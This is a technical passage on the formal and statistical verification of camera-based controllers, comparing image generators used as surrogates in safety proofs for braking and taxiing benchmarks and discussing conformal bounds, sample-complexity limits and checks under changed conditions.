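In the benchmark of Cai and colleagues, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance d to that vehicle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. A perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A controller trained by reinforcement learning combines this estimate with the true speed and sets a braking command u between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. With a time step Δ of 0.05 seconds, the next state is

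d′ = d − vΔ,  v′ = v − (2.53 + 5.40u)Δ.

The car passes if it stops before d reaches zero.

These equations determine the outcome in many cases without any image. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 metres to stop. In about 32 percent of starting states, the car is too fast and too close for any controller to stop it in time. The simulated car also slows by 2.53 m/s² with no braking at all, so from 10 m/s it stops within about 20 metres. Another 39 percent of starting states are therefore safe whatever the camera shows. The coverage assumption matters only for the remaining 29 percent or so, where the outcome depends on how hard the controller brakes.

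### Random latents in a very narrow range

The grey-image surrogate of Cai and colleagues is a conditional GAN that receives the distance and four latent variables. In the standard form of this method, the generator g and the discriminator D compete over one quantity:

E[log D(o | d)] + E[log(1 − D(g(d, z) | d))].

Here D(o | d) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that o is a real image taken at distance d. The discriminator is trained to raise the total and the generator to lower it. No term compares a generated image with a particular real one, so the generator is not directly penalised for leaving something out. Nothing assigns a meaning to the latents either, so they might come to control the light, the colour of the vehicle ahead, or something an engineer could not name.

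The generator is designed to take latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random latent falls in that range about 0.8 percent of the time, and all four fall in it together about four times in a billion. By comparison, the taxiing proof covered 64 percent of its latent square. Unless this generator is unusually sensitive near the centre of its range, the braking proof covers little more than one image per distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges will need more scalable verification.

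### One image for each distance and speed

Geng and colleagues argue that latents of this kind are harmful in a proof, because an engineer has no basis for choosing the limits of a variable with no physical meaning, and a wide range loosens the verifier's bounds on each pixel. Their surrogate is a decoder that turns the distance and speed into a single greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. They define the camera itself as a function of the state alone, so their description of the system omits lighting and weather.

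They train the decoder on pairs of states and images. For a real image o with HW pixels, the loss is

(1/HW) Σ wᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ(s) − oᵢⱼ)² + λ‖u(g(s)) − u(o)‖²,

where u(o) is the controller's action on image o. The first term is a squared pixel error in which some pixels count more than others. To set the weights, they slide a small patch over the image, replace the pixels under it with those of a reference image, and record how much the controller's action changes. Pixels under influential patches get high weights, and background that the controller ignores gets low ones. The second term penalises the decoder for causing the wrong action, and λ sets its strength.

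A surrogate of this kind has a limit that no training can remove. Suppose o₁ and o₂ are two real images of the same state in different light, and the surrogate's one image g(s) lies within δ of both. By the triangle inequality,

‖o₁ − o₂‖ ≤ ‖o₁ − g(s)‖ + ‖g(s) − o₂‖ ≤ 2δ.

So the tolerance δ must be at least half the distance between the two real images. If dusk darkened every pixel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the images would be 0.4 × 96 = 38.4 apart, and δ would have to be at least 19.2. An engineer can calculate this limit from two photographs before training a model. Training on both images does not help much, because minimising squared error tends to produce an image close to their average, which may resemble neither.

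In tests without such variation, the single image did well. Geng and colleagues computed the surrogate's reachable sets and counted how many new runs of the simulated system stayed inside them throughout. For braking, all the runs did, compared with 87.25 percent for a GAN they trained as a baseline. But on three simpler control tasks, the decoder's reachable sets contained only 36.5 to 48.75 percent of runs until the team widened them with a statistical margin. The braking runs lasted just ten steps, so errors had little time to build up. An earlier draft says the decoder struggles with cluttered backgrounds, several moving objects and large changes of lighting.

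A later version of the paper, retitled *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, adds uncertainty about the brakes by letting the braking force vary within a range that represents road friction and brake wear. The decoder still receives only the distance and speed, so a slippery road does not change the picture in this analysis. Rain would change both the friction and the picture.

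### A latent for the height of the sun

Akinwande and colleagues call their surrogate a stochastic world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's observations or states, and this one is stochastic because it can generate several images of the same state. For colour images of the braking task, its only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead.

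The state passes through a decoder that builds up a 32 by 32 feature map with eight channels. The latent acts only at the end, through an operation that rescales and shifts each channel h as a whole:

(1 + γ(z)) h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model applies this once to the last feature map and once to the image. The design ties the scene's geometry to the state and leaves its appearance to the latent. It also suits verifiers, which can bound a product of two limited quantities with a standard method.

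The training loss is the average absolute pixel error plus 1 − SSIM. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window. For windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

with small constants c₁ and c₂ to prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. A window with the right brightness but the wrong pattern has a low covariance and therefore a low score. Because CARLA supplies the sun's altitude for every frame, each generated image has a specific target, as in the autoencoders of Wong and Kolter.

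The coverage assumption is easier to examine when the latent is a physical quantity, such as the sun's altitude. An engineer can see that the proof includes a low sun and excludes night, but can't tell which conditions a range of −0.01 to 0.01 excludes when the latent has no physical meaning. A tester who knows the sun's altitude in a real image can also generate a candidate match without a search. If the generated image is within δ of the real one, the real image is covered.

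The range of conditions is still narrow. The formal description of the system includes lighting and weather, but only the sun varies, and all the roads are in one simulated town. No latent variable represents rain, fog or headlights.

Shadows are a harder case, because the model cannot fully represent the effects of sun altitude even though altitude is one of its latents. The model multiplies the feature map by altitude once and the image by altitude once, so for a fixed state every pixel is a quadratic function of altitude, before a final step squeezes it into range. A car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 0.9 metres long when the sun is at 60 degrees and 8.5 metres long when it is at 10 degrees. As the edge of the shadow crosses a patch of road, that patch drops from sunlit grey to shaded grey and stays there. A quadratic cannot change abruptly between two mid-greys and then level off, so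 the model has to blur the moving edge. The blur may be slight in such a small image, but a moving shadow is what made TaxiNet fail on clear afternoons.

### What the cell counts measure

The benchmark divides the state space into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as safe if a verifier proves that every starting state in it leads to a stop, and as unsafe if a simulation with the surrogate ends in a collision.

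| Surrogate | Verification by | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The two grey rows use the same generator with the same latent range, so the images are the same in both. The drop from 3,868 unresolved cells to none therefore comes from better calculation and is not evidence about the camera.

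The earlier method proved only 2,669 cells safe, although roughly 3,800 are safe whatever image the controller receives. One cause is that it rounds the set of reachable states up to whole cells. A car 60 metres away and moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 centimetres in a step. If it starts at the edge of its cell, it enters the next one, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. Over repeated steps, the analysis moves the car all the way to the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every step, they could not prove any cell safe. They reached 2,669 by joining three steps into one large network and rounding only after the third.

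Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to 10 cut the unresolved share from 38.7 to 7.4 percent, because the car moves further between roundings. The number of proved cells rose, even though the car collided slightly more often in simulations at the slower rate.

Akinwande and colleagues resolved the remaining cells mainly by working backwards as well as forwards. They calculated which states could lead to a collision and showed that the car could not be in any of them at a point partway through its run. This settled 3,774 cells. The whole benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours. Of the 3,464 unsafe cells, about 3,300 contain a starting state from which even full braking could not have prevented a collision, so errors in perception and control account for few of the failures.

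On the colour version, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The proof covers the full 90 degrees of sun altitude, an advance on latents confined to ±0.01. Two simplifications made it possible. First, the world model has only about 29,000 parameters. The colour GAN that Cai and colleagues released has 3.86 million, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a high-end GPU. Second, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a smaller convolutional one. In a separate test with ten GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.384 metres against 0.166 for the attention network.

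For a single generator, there is a strict trade-off between coverage and ease of proof. Widening the latent range keeps every image the generator could already make and may add others, so coverage of real images can't fall and the number of provably safe cells can't rise. A deterministic surrogate is the extreme case, because it produces only one image for each state and so gives the easiest proof.

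A generator that produces a larger set of images than another does not necessarily cover more of reality, because the extra images may be unlike real ones. Geng and colleagues gave their baseline GAN latents between −0.05 and 0.05, and it produced much wider pixel ranges than their decoder. They then compared the safety results from each surrogate with simulated runs of the true system. All the braking cells classed as safe using the decoder were safe, compared with only 49.7 percent of those classed as safe using the GAN. The GAN's variation made verification harder but did not include the images that mattered for safety.

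### Closeness judged by the controller's action

Geng and colleagues propose judging a surrogate by the action version of the coverage assumption, which compares the controller's actions instead of the images. This makes the limit on deterministic surrogates less strict. If a controller brakes at 0.7 at noon and 0.3 at dusk from the same state, its braking on a single generated image must be off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. If it brakes equally in both, a single image can produce the right action for both, even if the real images look very different. A deterministic surrogate is therefore adequate to the extent that lighting doesn't affect the controller's braking, which an engineer can test on real images without a surrogate.

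In the later version of their paper, the decoder's average action error on the braking task was 0.0254, against 0.1226 for the GAN. The average deviation from the true trajectories was 4.45 percent, against 5.26 percent. An almost fivefold reduction in action error therefore came with only a 15 percent reduction in trajectory error. One likely reason is that scattered errors cancel out over a run while consistent ones add up. Their nominal brakes slow the car by up to about 9 m/s², so a braking command that is always 0.02 too low leaves the car 0.36 m/s too fast after two seconds. Errors that alternate between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low leave almost no difference in speed, even though their average absolute error is five times as large.

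These figures are also averages, not worst cases. In the braking runs, the "real" image at each step is the stored frame with the nearest state, so the comparison ignores any difference between that frame and one rendered at the exact state.

As on MountainCar, a very heavy action penalty made the images worse, raising the image error on the braking task from 0.0076 to 0.0211. Geng and colleagues conclude that with such a heavy penalty, the decoder fits the controller it was given instead of the camera.

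A new controller therefore needs a new test. Suppose the current controller judges distance by the width of the vehicle ahead, and a retrained one uses the vehicle's brake lights. A decoder that draws the width correctly but blurs the lights would cause almost no action error with the old controller but could cause a large error with the new one. Setting λ to zero would not fully remove the dependence on the old controller, because the pixel weights also come from its behaviour.

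To check the surrogate again, the engineer can run the new controller on the stored real images and on the generated images for the same states, then compare the actions. New images are necessary only if the new controller takes the car into states that the stored images do not include. If the actions no longer agree, the engineer has to retrain the decoder and repeat the proof.

Akinwande and colleagues instead fitted their world model to the images alone. The model can therefore be reused with another controller, but any proof has to be repeated. They compared the distances that a perception network estimates from real and generated frames, but plotted only the median and the middle half of the results, which leaves out the largest errors.

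### Fidelity scores at a single latent value

Akinwande and colleagues also measured how closely each surrogate reproduces held-out frames, both for braking and for the taxiing task of Katz and colleagues. Lower is better for root mean square error (RMSE), the typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better for structural similarity (SSIM).

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
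|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
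| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models score better than the GANs throughout. The difference is largest in SSIM on the braking task, where the GANs get the overall brightness about right but lose the structure of the scene. The proof that 6,536 cells are safe on the grey benchmark uses the GAN with an SSIM of 0.449, not the world model.

None of these scores measures coverage, because nobody searched for the closest image each surrogate could generate. Each GAN generated one image per frame, with its latents at the centre of their range. The taxiing GAN's latents have to account for the painted dashes, so another value might have matched many frames better. The colour world model was given the sun's true altitude for each frame, but the GAN it was compared with was not. The world models for the other two tasks have no physical latent, and they also generated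 their images with latents at the centre of their range.

The choice of frames also affects the comparison. It favors the small taxiing GAN, which learned from a larger GAN trained on all 10,000 frames, including the ones held out here. It may put the braking GANs at a disadvantage, but their training data are unpublished. If Cai and colleagues trained them on a different road or with a different camera position, part of the GANs' error comes from the change of scene.

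On the taxiing images, the best world model has an RMSE of 0.0320 over 128 pixels at the latent value tested, so its frames are typically a Euclidean distance of about 0.36 from the real ones. In stress tests by Julian and colleagues, smaller disturbances of about 0.32 per image drove an earlier controller off the taxiway. On the colour braking images, the equivalent distance is about 6.5 over 3,072 pixel values.

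All the scores are averages, which can hide a serious miss. The colour test used 2,487 frames. If one frame were almost unrecognisable, with an RMSE of 0.5, removing it would lower the overall RMSE only from 0.1181 to 0.1177. The frames also come from just 50 drives, each with a single sun altitude, so the test sampled only 50 lighting conditions.

A better test could use the existing data. For each held-out frame, a tester could try every sun altitude in small steps and keep the closest image, then report the largest remaining distance and the largest difference in braking across all frames. This would still test the world model only against CARLA. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee linking the surrogate to the camera and that all their training and test frames were simulated. They name training on real camera data as a next step.

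## How many observations it takes to support a coverage claim

Suppose an engineer takes 3,000 held-out images, searches for the closest generated match to each, and finds every match within the tolerance. If the images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet, the 95 percent upper bound on the gap rate p, the probability that a new image is a coverage gap, is about 0.1 percent. This is because the chance of 3,000 covered images in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent and smaller when p is higher. After n tests with no gaps, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single gap would raise the bound for 3,000 images to about 0.16 percent.

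The bound holds only if the test images did not influence the surrogate or the tolerance. If the engineer finds a gap, retrains the generator and repeats the test on the same images, the second test may pass only because the generator has learned those images.

### Frames and runs

At one frame a second, a taxiing run of 238 frames lasts about four minutes. If each frame independently had a 0.1 percent chance of falling in a gap in the model's coverage, about 21 percent of runs (1 − 0.999²³⁸) would contain at least one such frame. Supporting a claim that at most 1 percent of runs are affected would take about 71,000 images, none of them in a gap.

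Gaps in real video are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame. A gap rate of 0.1 percent per frame would affect 0.1 percent of runs if every gap lasted a whole run, but 23.8 percent if no run had more than one frame with a gap. The engineer can avoid assuming how gaps cluster by testing whole runs. If 299 independent runs contain no gap in any frame, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of affected runs is 1 percent. Those runs contain 71,162 frames, almost exactly as many as before.

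Consecutive frames provide less information than independent ones because they show much the same scene, with the same sky and the same dirt on the lens. If the correlation between frames fades geometrically with time, a standard approximation for averages is to divide the number of frames by (1 + c)/(1 − c), where c is the correlation between neighbouring frames. With c = 0.9, a set of 3,000 frames is equivalent to about 158 independent ones, which raises the bound on the gap rate from 0.1 percent to about 1.9 percent.

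The evidence is weaker still for conditions that stay fixed for a whole drive. The frames in the colour test of the braking surrogate came from only 50 drives. Even if every frame had matched, the test would have shown only that at most 5.8 percent of drives have a gap.

### From measured distances to a tolerance

To count gaps, an engineer must first choose a tolerance. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and calculates the tolerance that achieves it.

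Suppose the engineer has measured the distance to the nearest generated image for 999 calibration images. If a new image comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. If the engineer sets the tolerance at the 990th smallest calibration distance, the new image therefore has a 99 percent chance of falling within it. With n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The search for matches can be imperfect as long as the engineer runs the same search on every image. A poor search overstates distances, which makes the tolerance larger but still valid.

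Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, describe two limits of the method. It needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples, which is 99 for a 99 percent guarantee, and with fewer the bound is infinite. The stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the true coverage varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. In the example, this distribution has a mean of 99 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twenty gives a tolerance that covers less than 98.4 percent of new images.

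The difference is larger for stricter guarantees. The largest of 999 distances bounds a new distance with 99.9 percent probability on average across calibration sets, but there is a 37 percent chance that the true probability for a given set is lower. To be 95 percent sure of reaching 99.9 percent, the engineer needs 2,995 images, essentially the same number as in the zero-failure test.

The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the calibration scores and the new score would not change their joint distribution. A summer calibration set and a winter flight, for example, are not exchangeable. Hsu and Tsukamoto describe a weighted version that relies more on calibration data resembling the new case, but its guarantee is weaker. With equal weights, a 99 percent guarantee falls to about 94 percent, provided someone can justify the assumption that swapping the new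 score with any calibration score changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points.

### Whole-run guarantees in four safety proofs

Extending a bound from one image to a whole run raises the same problem of dependence. A common workaround, described in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the permitted error equally among the steps. For a 95 percent guarantee over 238 steps, each step may fail only 0.021 percent of the time, which requires at least 4,759 calibration runs.

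Scoring each run by its largest error, as in *Bridging Dimensions*, reduces the minimum to 19 runs. However, a large error at one step can then set the bound for every step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier remedy that multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum, choosing the weights to make the bounds tight.

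Another way to tighten the bounds is to divide the states instead of the time steps. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) splits the state space into M regions because perception errors often depend on the state, as when speed blurs an image. It scores each run by its largest error within a region and allows each region an error rate of α/M. With five regions, 99 calibration runs can support a 95 percent guarantee for the whole run. The engineer should choose the regions using separate runs, because fitting them to the calibration runs would make those runs look easier than new ones.

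The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the perception network's error in estimating the state from real observations stays within its regional bounds throughout a new run, and the calculated reachable sets contain the whole trajectory. The proof uses no image generator, so it doesn't need a generative model that covers the camera's images. It does require new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs and to use the same controller, since a new controller may take the system to states where the network is less accurate.

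*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work on single-image decoders, keeps the generator but measures its effect on motion. From each sampled start, the system runs once with real camera images and once with generated ones. The score is the largest distance between the two trajectories over 20 steps. The paper widens the reachable sets by the conformal bound on this score. It proves that a new real trajectory stays inside the widened sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α, or 95 percent in the experiments. The generator could fail to produce many real images without invalidating this guarantee, provided the trajectories stay close.

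Widening the sets made the proofs much harder for one of the three tasks, CartPole, in which a controller has to keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The margin was 0.093, which for an angle in radians is 5.3 degrees, nearly half the allowed tilt in either direction. The share of successful starting cells that the verifier could confirm fell from 85 to 13 percent, compared with a drop from 96 to 94 percent for MountainCar.

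The experiments also establish less than the theorem. Geng and colleagues widened only the final set, which supports a claim about reaching the goal at step 20 but not about staying safe before then. The 95 percent guarantee is also an average over starting states in the whole region, which they divided into 3,600 cells for CartPole. If starting states are uniformly distributed, every failure could start in the same 180 cells and the guarantee would still hold.

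Only one of the four proofs depends on the surrogate covering the camera's images. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma and colleagues apply statistics to the starting states and treat coverage as a worst-case premise. They sample 2,000 starts and verify each against every latent value. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, then gives a lower bound on the share of all starts that are safe:

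verified share − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)), or verified share − 3.0 percentage points.

This bound holds with 95 percent confidence and applies to every real lighting and weather condition, but only if the coverage assumption is true. It is also loose when nothing fails. If all 2,000 starts pass, it guarantees 97.0 percent, while the zero-failure calculation gives 99.85 percent.

The 2026 conference version adds a test of the coverage assumption. For each held-out image, the test searches for the latent value that gives the closest match, using generators with 2 to 64 latent variables. The average squared error fell rapidly as the number of latent variables rose. Ma and colleagues call this evaluation pessimistic because the search may miss a better match. The search can overstate the error for each image, but the test reports average error, while the coverage assumption concerns the worst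 image.

*Conformal Reachability* replaces the known equations of motion with a learned model. It uses conformal prediction to bound the model's error at each step, checks whether every state within those bounds is safe, and adds a bound for the unknown distribution of starting states. The method guarantees that the system stays safe over a finite horizon with a stated probability. It makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics, which may be random, but it too needs calibration data that represent future runs.

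### Estimating what has not been seen

An engineer can also estimate how often new conditions will turn up. Suppose a log of 100 independent runs contains 52 in clear daylight, 25 under cloud, 12 in rain, five in low sun, two in fog, and one each in snow, hail, smoke and darkness. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will bring a condition missing from the log is the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, which here is 4 percent.

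The estimate treats each logged run as if it were the next one. If the engineer removes a run from the log, its condition is missing from the other 99 exactly when it occurred only once. This is true of four of the 100 runs, so the estimated chance that the next run meets a new condition is 4 percent. With only four such runs, the estimate is rough and could easily be 2 percentage points too high or too low.

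The estimate depends on how the engineer divides conditions into categories. If every distinct image were its own category, each would appear once and the estimate would be 100 percent. A single category for all bad weather would hide the difference between hail and fog. The estimate also does not identify the missing conditions, which the surrogate may or may not be able to generate.

### Small probabilities and distant regions

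The conformal bounds and the Good–Turing estimate both concern the probability of a miss, so neither limits how large a rare miss can be. Suppose 99.9 percent of runs end within a metre of the centre line and the rest end 30 metres from it, on the grass. A reachable set that includes only the first group misses just 0.1 percent of runs, but its worst-case error is 29 metres.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many samples it takes to avoid such errors. The system's state x follows dx/dt = F(x), starting in an n-dimensional set S₀. A tester picks N independent random starts, runs each for time T, and uses the endpoints to estimate the set of all states the system can reach at that time. The error is measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of the greatest distance from any reachable state to the estimated set and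 the greatest distance from any point in the estimate to the reachable set.

A sample can reveal every region only if every region has enough probability. Liu and colleagues guarantee this with conditions on the starting set, the dynamics and the sampling:

- The starting set has the same volume as an n-dimensional ball of radius R. Every point within a distance r₀ of its complement (everything outside the set) has a single nearest point there. It follows that every point of the set lies in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside it, which excludes thin spikes and sharp corners.
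- F is Lipschitz with constant L, so its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two nearby runs can then separate by at most a factor of e^(LT).
- The sampling density is nowhere less than a fraction ρ of the uniform density.

Now take any reachable endpoint and draw a ball of radius r around it. All starts within e^(−LT)r of the corresponding start end inside this ball. By the first condition, at least a fraction 1/2ⁿ of that small neighbourhood lies in S₀. A random run therefore ends in the ball with probability at least ρ(r / 2e^(LT)R)ⁿ. With enough samples, every such ball is likely to contain one. The upper bound says that

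N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ) (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ [ln(8ⁿ(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/α)]

samples are enough to put an endpoint within r of every reachable state, with probability at least 1 − α.

The lower bound applies to every possible way of estimating the set from independent samples. If

N < ½ (e^(LT)R/2r)ⁿ ln(1/2α),

then for each estimator there is at least one problem satisfying the conditions on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than α. This is a minimax bound, meaning that it describes the best any method can do on its worst problem. An easier problem may need far fewer samples.

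The table shows both bounds for R/r = 20, α = 0.05, uniform sampling and no growth from the dynamics. The lower bound also requires r₀ to be between about 2.8 and 5 times r.

| Dimensions | Fewer samples than this can fail | This many samples are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 84,000 |
| 4 | 11,500 | 950 million |
| 6 | 1.15 million | 8.8 trillion |
| 10 | 11.5 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

The true requirement could lie anywhere in a wide range that widens with dimension, but both columns grow exponentially. At this accuracy, each extra dimension multiplies the lower bound by ten. If the dynamics also double the distance between neighbouring runs, the lower bound in ten dimensions rises to about 12 trillion.

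The proof of the lower bound uses two large balls that are identical except for the position of a small hole, whose radius is slightly more than 2r. A sample can distinguish the two sets only if it lands where one of them has its hole. With R/r = 20, the chance is about 1 in 100 in two dimensions and 1 in 10 billion in ten dimensions. Until a sample lands there, an estimator can only guess which set the samples came from.

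A safety proof could avoid that guess by filling both holes, since adding unreachable states only makes the proof more cautious. A coverage test can't do this, because its purpose is to check whether real observations occur where the surrogate generates nothing. Suppose real conditions fill a ball of radius 20r evenly in n dimensions, and the surrogate leaves a hole of radius 2r. Observations within r of the hole's centre are more than r from anything generated. A random observation falls there with probability 1/20ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs about 1,200 observations in two dimensions and about 31 trillion in ten.

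### What counts as a dimension

The theorems of Liu and colleagues concern reachable states, so they apply to camera images only by analogy. The conditions in front of the camera replace the starting set, the camera replaces the dynamics, and the image's sensitivity to those conditions replaces e^(LT). That sensitivity can be very large where the edge of a shadow crosses a pixel.

The number of dimensions in this analogy, n, is the number of independent ways the scene can vary. A processed runway image has 128 pixels, but if only the aircraft's offset, heading, position along the runway and the sun's altitude vary, n is 4. The resulting images form a thin curved sheet in the space of all 128-pixel images. This violates the first condition, so the argument has to use the space of physical conditions instead. Rain, cloud and worn paint each add at least one dimension.

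Rare conditions lower ρ. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues sampled starting points from the same disc, either evenly or with one of several densities that faded to zero at the edge. After a million samples, one estimator's error was 0.007 with even sampling and 0.18 with the fastest-fading density. Images collected in ordinary service resemble the faded samples because they include few examples of extreme weather. An engineer can raise ρ by collecting images evenly across conditions, but the share of gaps in that sample no longer estimates the rate in service unless the engineer reweights the results.

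### Targeted sampling and extra structure

A tester can choose samples deliberately instead of at random. Liu and colleagues tried an adversarial method that adjusts each starting point to push its endpoint away from those already found. They used simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. With 3,000 samples, the method reduced the error by 39, 36 and 31 percent respectively. With three samples, it did slightly worse than random sampling on the two larger arms, probably because it concentrated on a few extreme directions.

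Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted sampling improves the constants but does not remove the dependence on dimension. Their fitted curves suggest a somewhat larger benefit over the range they tested. Halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples in four dimensions and 65 times as many in eight. With targeted sampling, the factor still rose with dimension, but only from about 7 to 23. The evidence on targeted sampling is purely experimental because the lower bound covers only independent samples.

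The theorems already assume smoothness, so smoothness alone cannot remove the exponential growth. Liu and colleagues suggest using more specific physical knowledge, such as conservation of energy or contraction, where neighbouring runs move closer together. Their robot arms show some of this benefit, because the tracking controller limited the spread of the runs and the error therefore grew only slowly with time. A taxiing controller that steers back towards the centre line should have a similar effect on the aircraft's state, but not on the variety of weather in its camera images.

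For images, it would help most to have evidence that conditions affect the surrogate's errors separately. Testing ten conditions at ten settings each takes 10 billion images if every combination matters, but only 100 if the engineer can vary one condition at a time and add up the errors. Such evidence would be hard to get for an outdoor camera, because low sun on a wet runway produces glare that neither produces alone, and a test that varied them one at a time would miss it.

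## Checking a perception model in a changed environment

Conformal bounds and similar guarantees hold only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to test whether a safety bound still applies when conditions change, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They give each vision error a range of probabilities and calculate a safety bound that holds for every probability in those ranges. They then estimate the chance that the error probabilities in the new environment fall within the same ranges. The proof uses no generated images, so its coverage assumption is instead that the true probability of each error lies within its range in every state.

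### From error counts to a safety bound

Their running example is MountainCar, with a network that estimates the car's position from a picture. They divide the car's possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and the network's errors into 11 ranges. For each tile, they count how many errors from a set of training images fall in each range, and convert each count into an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval.

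In a simplified example with invented counts, suppose 10 of 100 training images in one tile produce a bad estimate and the rest produce a good one. The engineer allows a 5 percent chance, α, that the intervals are wrong. Splitting α equally between the two kinds of estimate and the two ends of each interval gives each end 1.25 percent. If the true rate of bad estimates were 18.8 percent, a count of 10 or fewer would occur 1.25 percent of the time. If the rate were 4.4 percent, a count of 10 or more would be equally rare. The interval for the rate of bad estimates therefore runs from 4.4 to 18.8 percent.

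The method then uses the controller and the equations of motion to calculate, for each tile and each kind of error, which tiles the car could reach next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite map of states whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. A model checker, a program that analyses every path through such a map, then finds the lowest probability of success that the ranges allow. Suppose the car succeeds 99 percent of the time after a good estimate and 60 percent of the time after a bad one. The model checker uses the worst rate of bad estimates, 18.8 percent, and returns a success probability of 91.7 percent. The observed rate of 10 percent would have given 95.1 percent.

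The last step uses images from the new environment. Peper and colleagues begin by treating every possible set of error probabilities as equally plausible, then update this belief with the new counts. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each set of probabilities after the new evidence. The share of the posterior that lies inside the intervals is the confidence that the model is still valid for that tile. For the interval of 4.4 to 18.8 percent, the confidence would be:

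| New images | Bad estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 20 | 34% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 56% |

In the last row, the rate of bad estimates is the same as in training, but ten images are too few to confirm it.

A smaller α gives wider intervals, which are more likely to remain valid but support a weaker safety bound. In the extreme case, intervals from 0 to 100 percent would be valid in any environment but would allow almost no safety guarantee. If the engineer reduces α to 0.1 percent, the upper limit rises from 18.8 to 24.3 percent. The confidence for 20 bad estimates in 100 rises from 34 to 82 percent, while the safety bound falls from 91.7 to 89.5 percent. Peper and colleagues found the same trade-off in both of their experiments.

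The method also assumes that the conditions affecting the camera change at random at every step. If 10 percent of estimates are bad and errors are independent, the probability of five bad estimates in a row is 1 in 100,000. If all the errors come from low sun that lasts for a whole run and makes every estimate in it bad, the probability is 1 in 10. The error rate in each tile could be the same in both cases, so the validity check would not detect the difference.

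### A waypoint task and a mountain car

In the first experiment, an agent on a plane must come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The task has no camera, so a program adds random noise to the waypoint's position to imitate the errors of a vision system. Peper and colleagues divided the plane into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α at 5 percent, the model checker guaranteed a success probability of 69 to 84 percent, depending on the starting point.

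They then simulated changed environments by shifting the estimates by a fixed amount. Four datasets from the original environment gave confidences of 0.65 to 0.78, and ten shifted environments all gave 0.00. The confidences separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. The smallest was 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target, and it reduced the agent's success rate from 100 to 50.5 percent, so counting failures would also have detected it.

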